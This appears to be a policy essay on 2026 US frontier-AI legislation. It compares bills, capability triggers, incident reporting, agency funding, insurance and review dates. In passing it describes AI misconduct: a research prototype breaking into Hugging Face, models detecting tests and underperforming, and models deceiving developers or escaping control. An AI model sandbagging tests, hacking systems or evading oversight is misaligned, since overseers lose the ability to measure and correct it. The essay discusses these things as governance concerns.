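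A policy window can close before anyone has written a workable law. The solution is to write the law before the window opens, as Dutch engineers did with their plans for closing the sea inlets.

Congress already had a draft AI law when OpenAI made its first statement about the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a 269-page outline of federal AI law on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced its central part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. They may have planned to introduce the bill that week anyway, but they could not have done so without the draft. A separate "kill switch" bill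 appeared the same day, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

AI bills still need a vote after they are drafted. By mid-September, 11 had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of three rival Senate bills (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

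The drawback of this approach is that industry can have a draft ready too. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company said the draft included "sensible policies". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, uses the same numbers to define catastrophic risk, so the harm threshold is probably not the main difference between the two bills.

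### Rules that depend on measured abilities

Legislators can decide now what must happen if an AI system reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a law could require a company to keep a model off the internet once tests show that it can break into well-defended computers. Companies may resist such a rule less while its cost is hypothetical, and it would take effect even if the public had lost interest by then.

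Since 1970, American unemployment insurance has automatically extended benefits in any state where unemployment passes a set level. Congress has often had to pass emergency extensions as well, because the trigger responded too slowly. A trigger for AI policy could also respond too slowly.

Ability is also much harder to measure in AI than in the labour market. A company might choose easy tests, or a model might detect a test and perform below its ability. Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, supports the FRONTIER Act partly for this reason. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Triggers such as a company's revenue are easier to apply but miss some dangers. The June draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's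 *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a small firm with a dangerous model could have been exempt.

The government can start measuring AI capabilities before anyone agrees on what should trigger action. According to Rep. George Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, track how well AI systems carry out AI research on their own.

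### Reporting accidents and near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which any pilot could report such an error, so that all airlines could learn from it.

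Compulsory reporting would do the same for AI, and officials would not have to wait for a newspaper to discover an incident, as they did with Google's. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that state laws require actual harm for some kinds of incident, while the June federal draft did not. But the draft left out cases where a model deceives its developers to evade their controls, which the state laws include. A good law would cover both this kind of deception and an agent's escape that hurts no one, since both are near misses. The kill switch bill from Rep. Ted Lieu's office would also make companies preserve the records that investigators need.

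A broad definition could bring officials so many trivial reports that they stop paying attention, as people do with constant phone alerts. California already has to decide which reports to examine first, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of the state's AI law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

### An agency with secure funding

The strength of a testing requirement depends on the agency that carries it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that CAISI, for example, would need enough staff to keep up with every major release. It adds that because there are only about five leading companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

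The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its current $15 million, and let it pay experts above the normal government scale, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Congress would still have had to vote each year to provide the authorised money. It once ordered NASA to find smaller asteroids without funding the telescope needed for the search.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress tried to solve this problem for a new consumer finance agency by funding it through the central bank instead of the annual budget. That protected the agency from ordinary budget cuts for more than a decade. But in 2025, a hostile administration ordered the agency's staff to stop most work, and Congress cut the agency's funding cap by almost half. Secure funding protects an agency from neglect much better than from opponents in power. It also makes a badly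 run agency harder for voters to correct.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even when no official or voter is watching. It works poorly for the largest harms, which is why the $10 billion firm in the earlier example would not pay $50 million a year for a safety programme, even though it had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm.

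Now suppose the law makes the firm buy $100 billion of insurance. A fair premium would be 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million a year. If the insurer dropped the premium once the danger was gone, the firm would save money by paying for the safety programme.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Since 1957 American reactor operators have had to carry insurance, and a later amendment requires them all to contribute to a shared fund if one reactor has a severe accident. Together these cover about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at roughly that level, so victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above it.

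AI insurers would also struggle to set premiums because they would have no past catastrophes to base them on. Premiums that were too low would falsely reassure companies. No insurance could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the insurers, so this design suits serious accidents better than the worst ones.

### Review dates

The swine flu campaign of 1976 continued after its justification had weakened, partly because nobody had set a date to reconsider it. A review date makes officials reconsider a rule when neither fear nor boredom is pressing them to do so. The Montreal Protocol requires governments to assess its limits at least every four years, which has helped them tighten the treaty as the science improved.

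An expiry date is riskier because the rule disappears if legislators do nothing. Much of the American pandemic preparedness law lapsed this way in 2023. Keeping a precaution in force unless the review finds against it is safer for a public whose attention fades. But a useless rule can also survive, especially if the officials who run it also conduct the review.

An expiry date can sometimes help precaution. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development, but only for three years, according to Roll Call. If Congress had then done nothing, the states would have regained their powers.

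### Laws and proposals in December 2026

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

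| Measure | Status | Main powers | If officials lose interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Independent checks, but no binding federal safety standards | Checks continue, and the power to block models may go unused |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Developers need approval before release | Models wait for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testers inside companies, binding standards, liability | Lawsuits continue, but new standards may stall |
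| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed | Outlaws superintelligent AI and pauses advanced development | The ban stays, but pressure to repeal it grows |
| US testing framework | Operating | Voluntary tests before release | Companies or the president can end it |
| EU AI Act | In force | Officials can evaluate models, restrict sales and fine companies | Legal duties remain, but enforcement may slow |

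The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing loss of control before a product reaches the public. Its testers would examine models before companies used them internally, so it could have covered the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face. It would also let CAISI require human oversight of AI research and limit how fast a company's systems gain abilities. In September, Schiff had argued for a similar measure, independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

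Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the ban on superintelligence in September. The ban would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that existing systems already have those traits.

### Which measures would last?

The voluntary framework is the easiest to undo because it rests on an executive order. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on the first day of his second term. The current framework is less voluntary than its name suggests. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The White House has also given leading developers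 until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. But a president could drop these demands too.

The key difference among the bills is what happens when officials do not act. A power to block dangerous models has no effect unless an official is willing to confront a company. Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, a company cannot release a model until an official approves it, so delay hurts the company instead of the public. Companies would then have a reason to want a well-staffed regulator. In 1992 American drug companies agreed to pay fees to the agency that approves medicines, because slow reviews were keeping their products off the market. But AI companies might also use delays to argue for abolishing the licence.

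The SAFE AI Act's liability rules would probably last longest, since people harmed by an AI system would have a reason to sue long after news coverage had faded. Its other main provisions are more vulnerable to a loss of public attention. The emergency power to halt models would start almost at once, but most measures would take effect 18 months after passage, or in September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027. Officials would write the detailed standards during those months, when companies would still be following every draft but most voters would not.

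Legislators can weaken even a law that is in full effect. In 2010 Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018, a decade after the financial crisis, it raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in 2023. Poor management and weak supervision also contributed, so the bank might have failed even under the old threshold.

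A ban on superintelligence would face stronger pressure than the ban on CFC sprays did. The CFC ban lasted partly because shoppers could buy roll-on deodorant instead, but a company that had to stop developing its best systems would have no such substitute. Fewer than a third of Americans want even a temporary halt, and if the ban succeeded, the public would see nothing happen.

The laws already in force have the best prospects. The European Parliament and most national governments must agree to any change in the EU's AI Act, although the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay some of its rules on high-risk uses. In the United States, California's law requires leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Singer and colleagues see California's law as a way to gather evidence for stronger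 rules later, since acting too early could entrench bad policy but waiting too long could leave people unprotected. To escape these duties, a company would have to persuade several state legislatures to drop them, or persuade Congress to override all the state laws at once.
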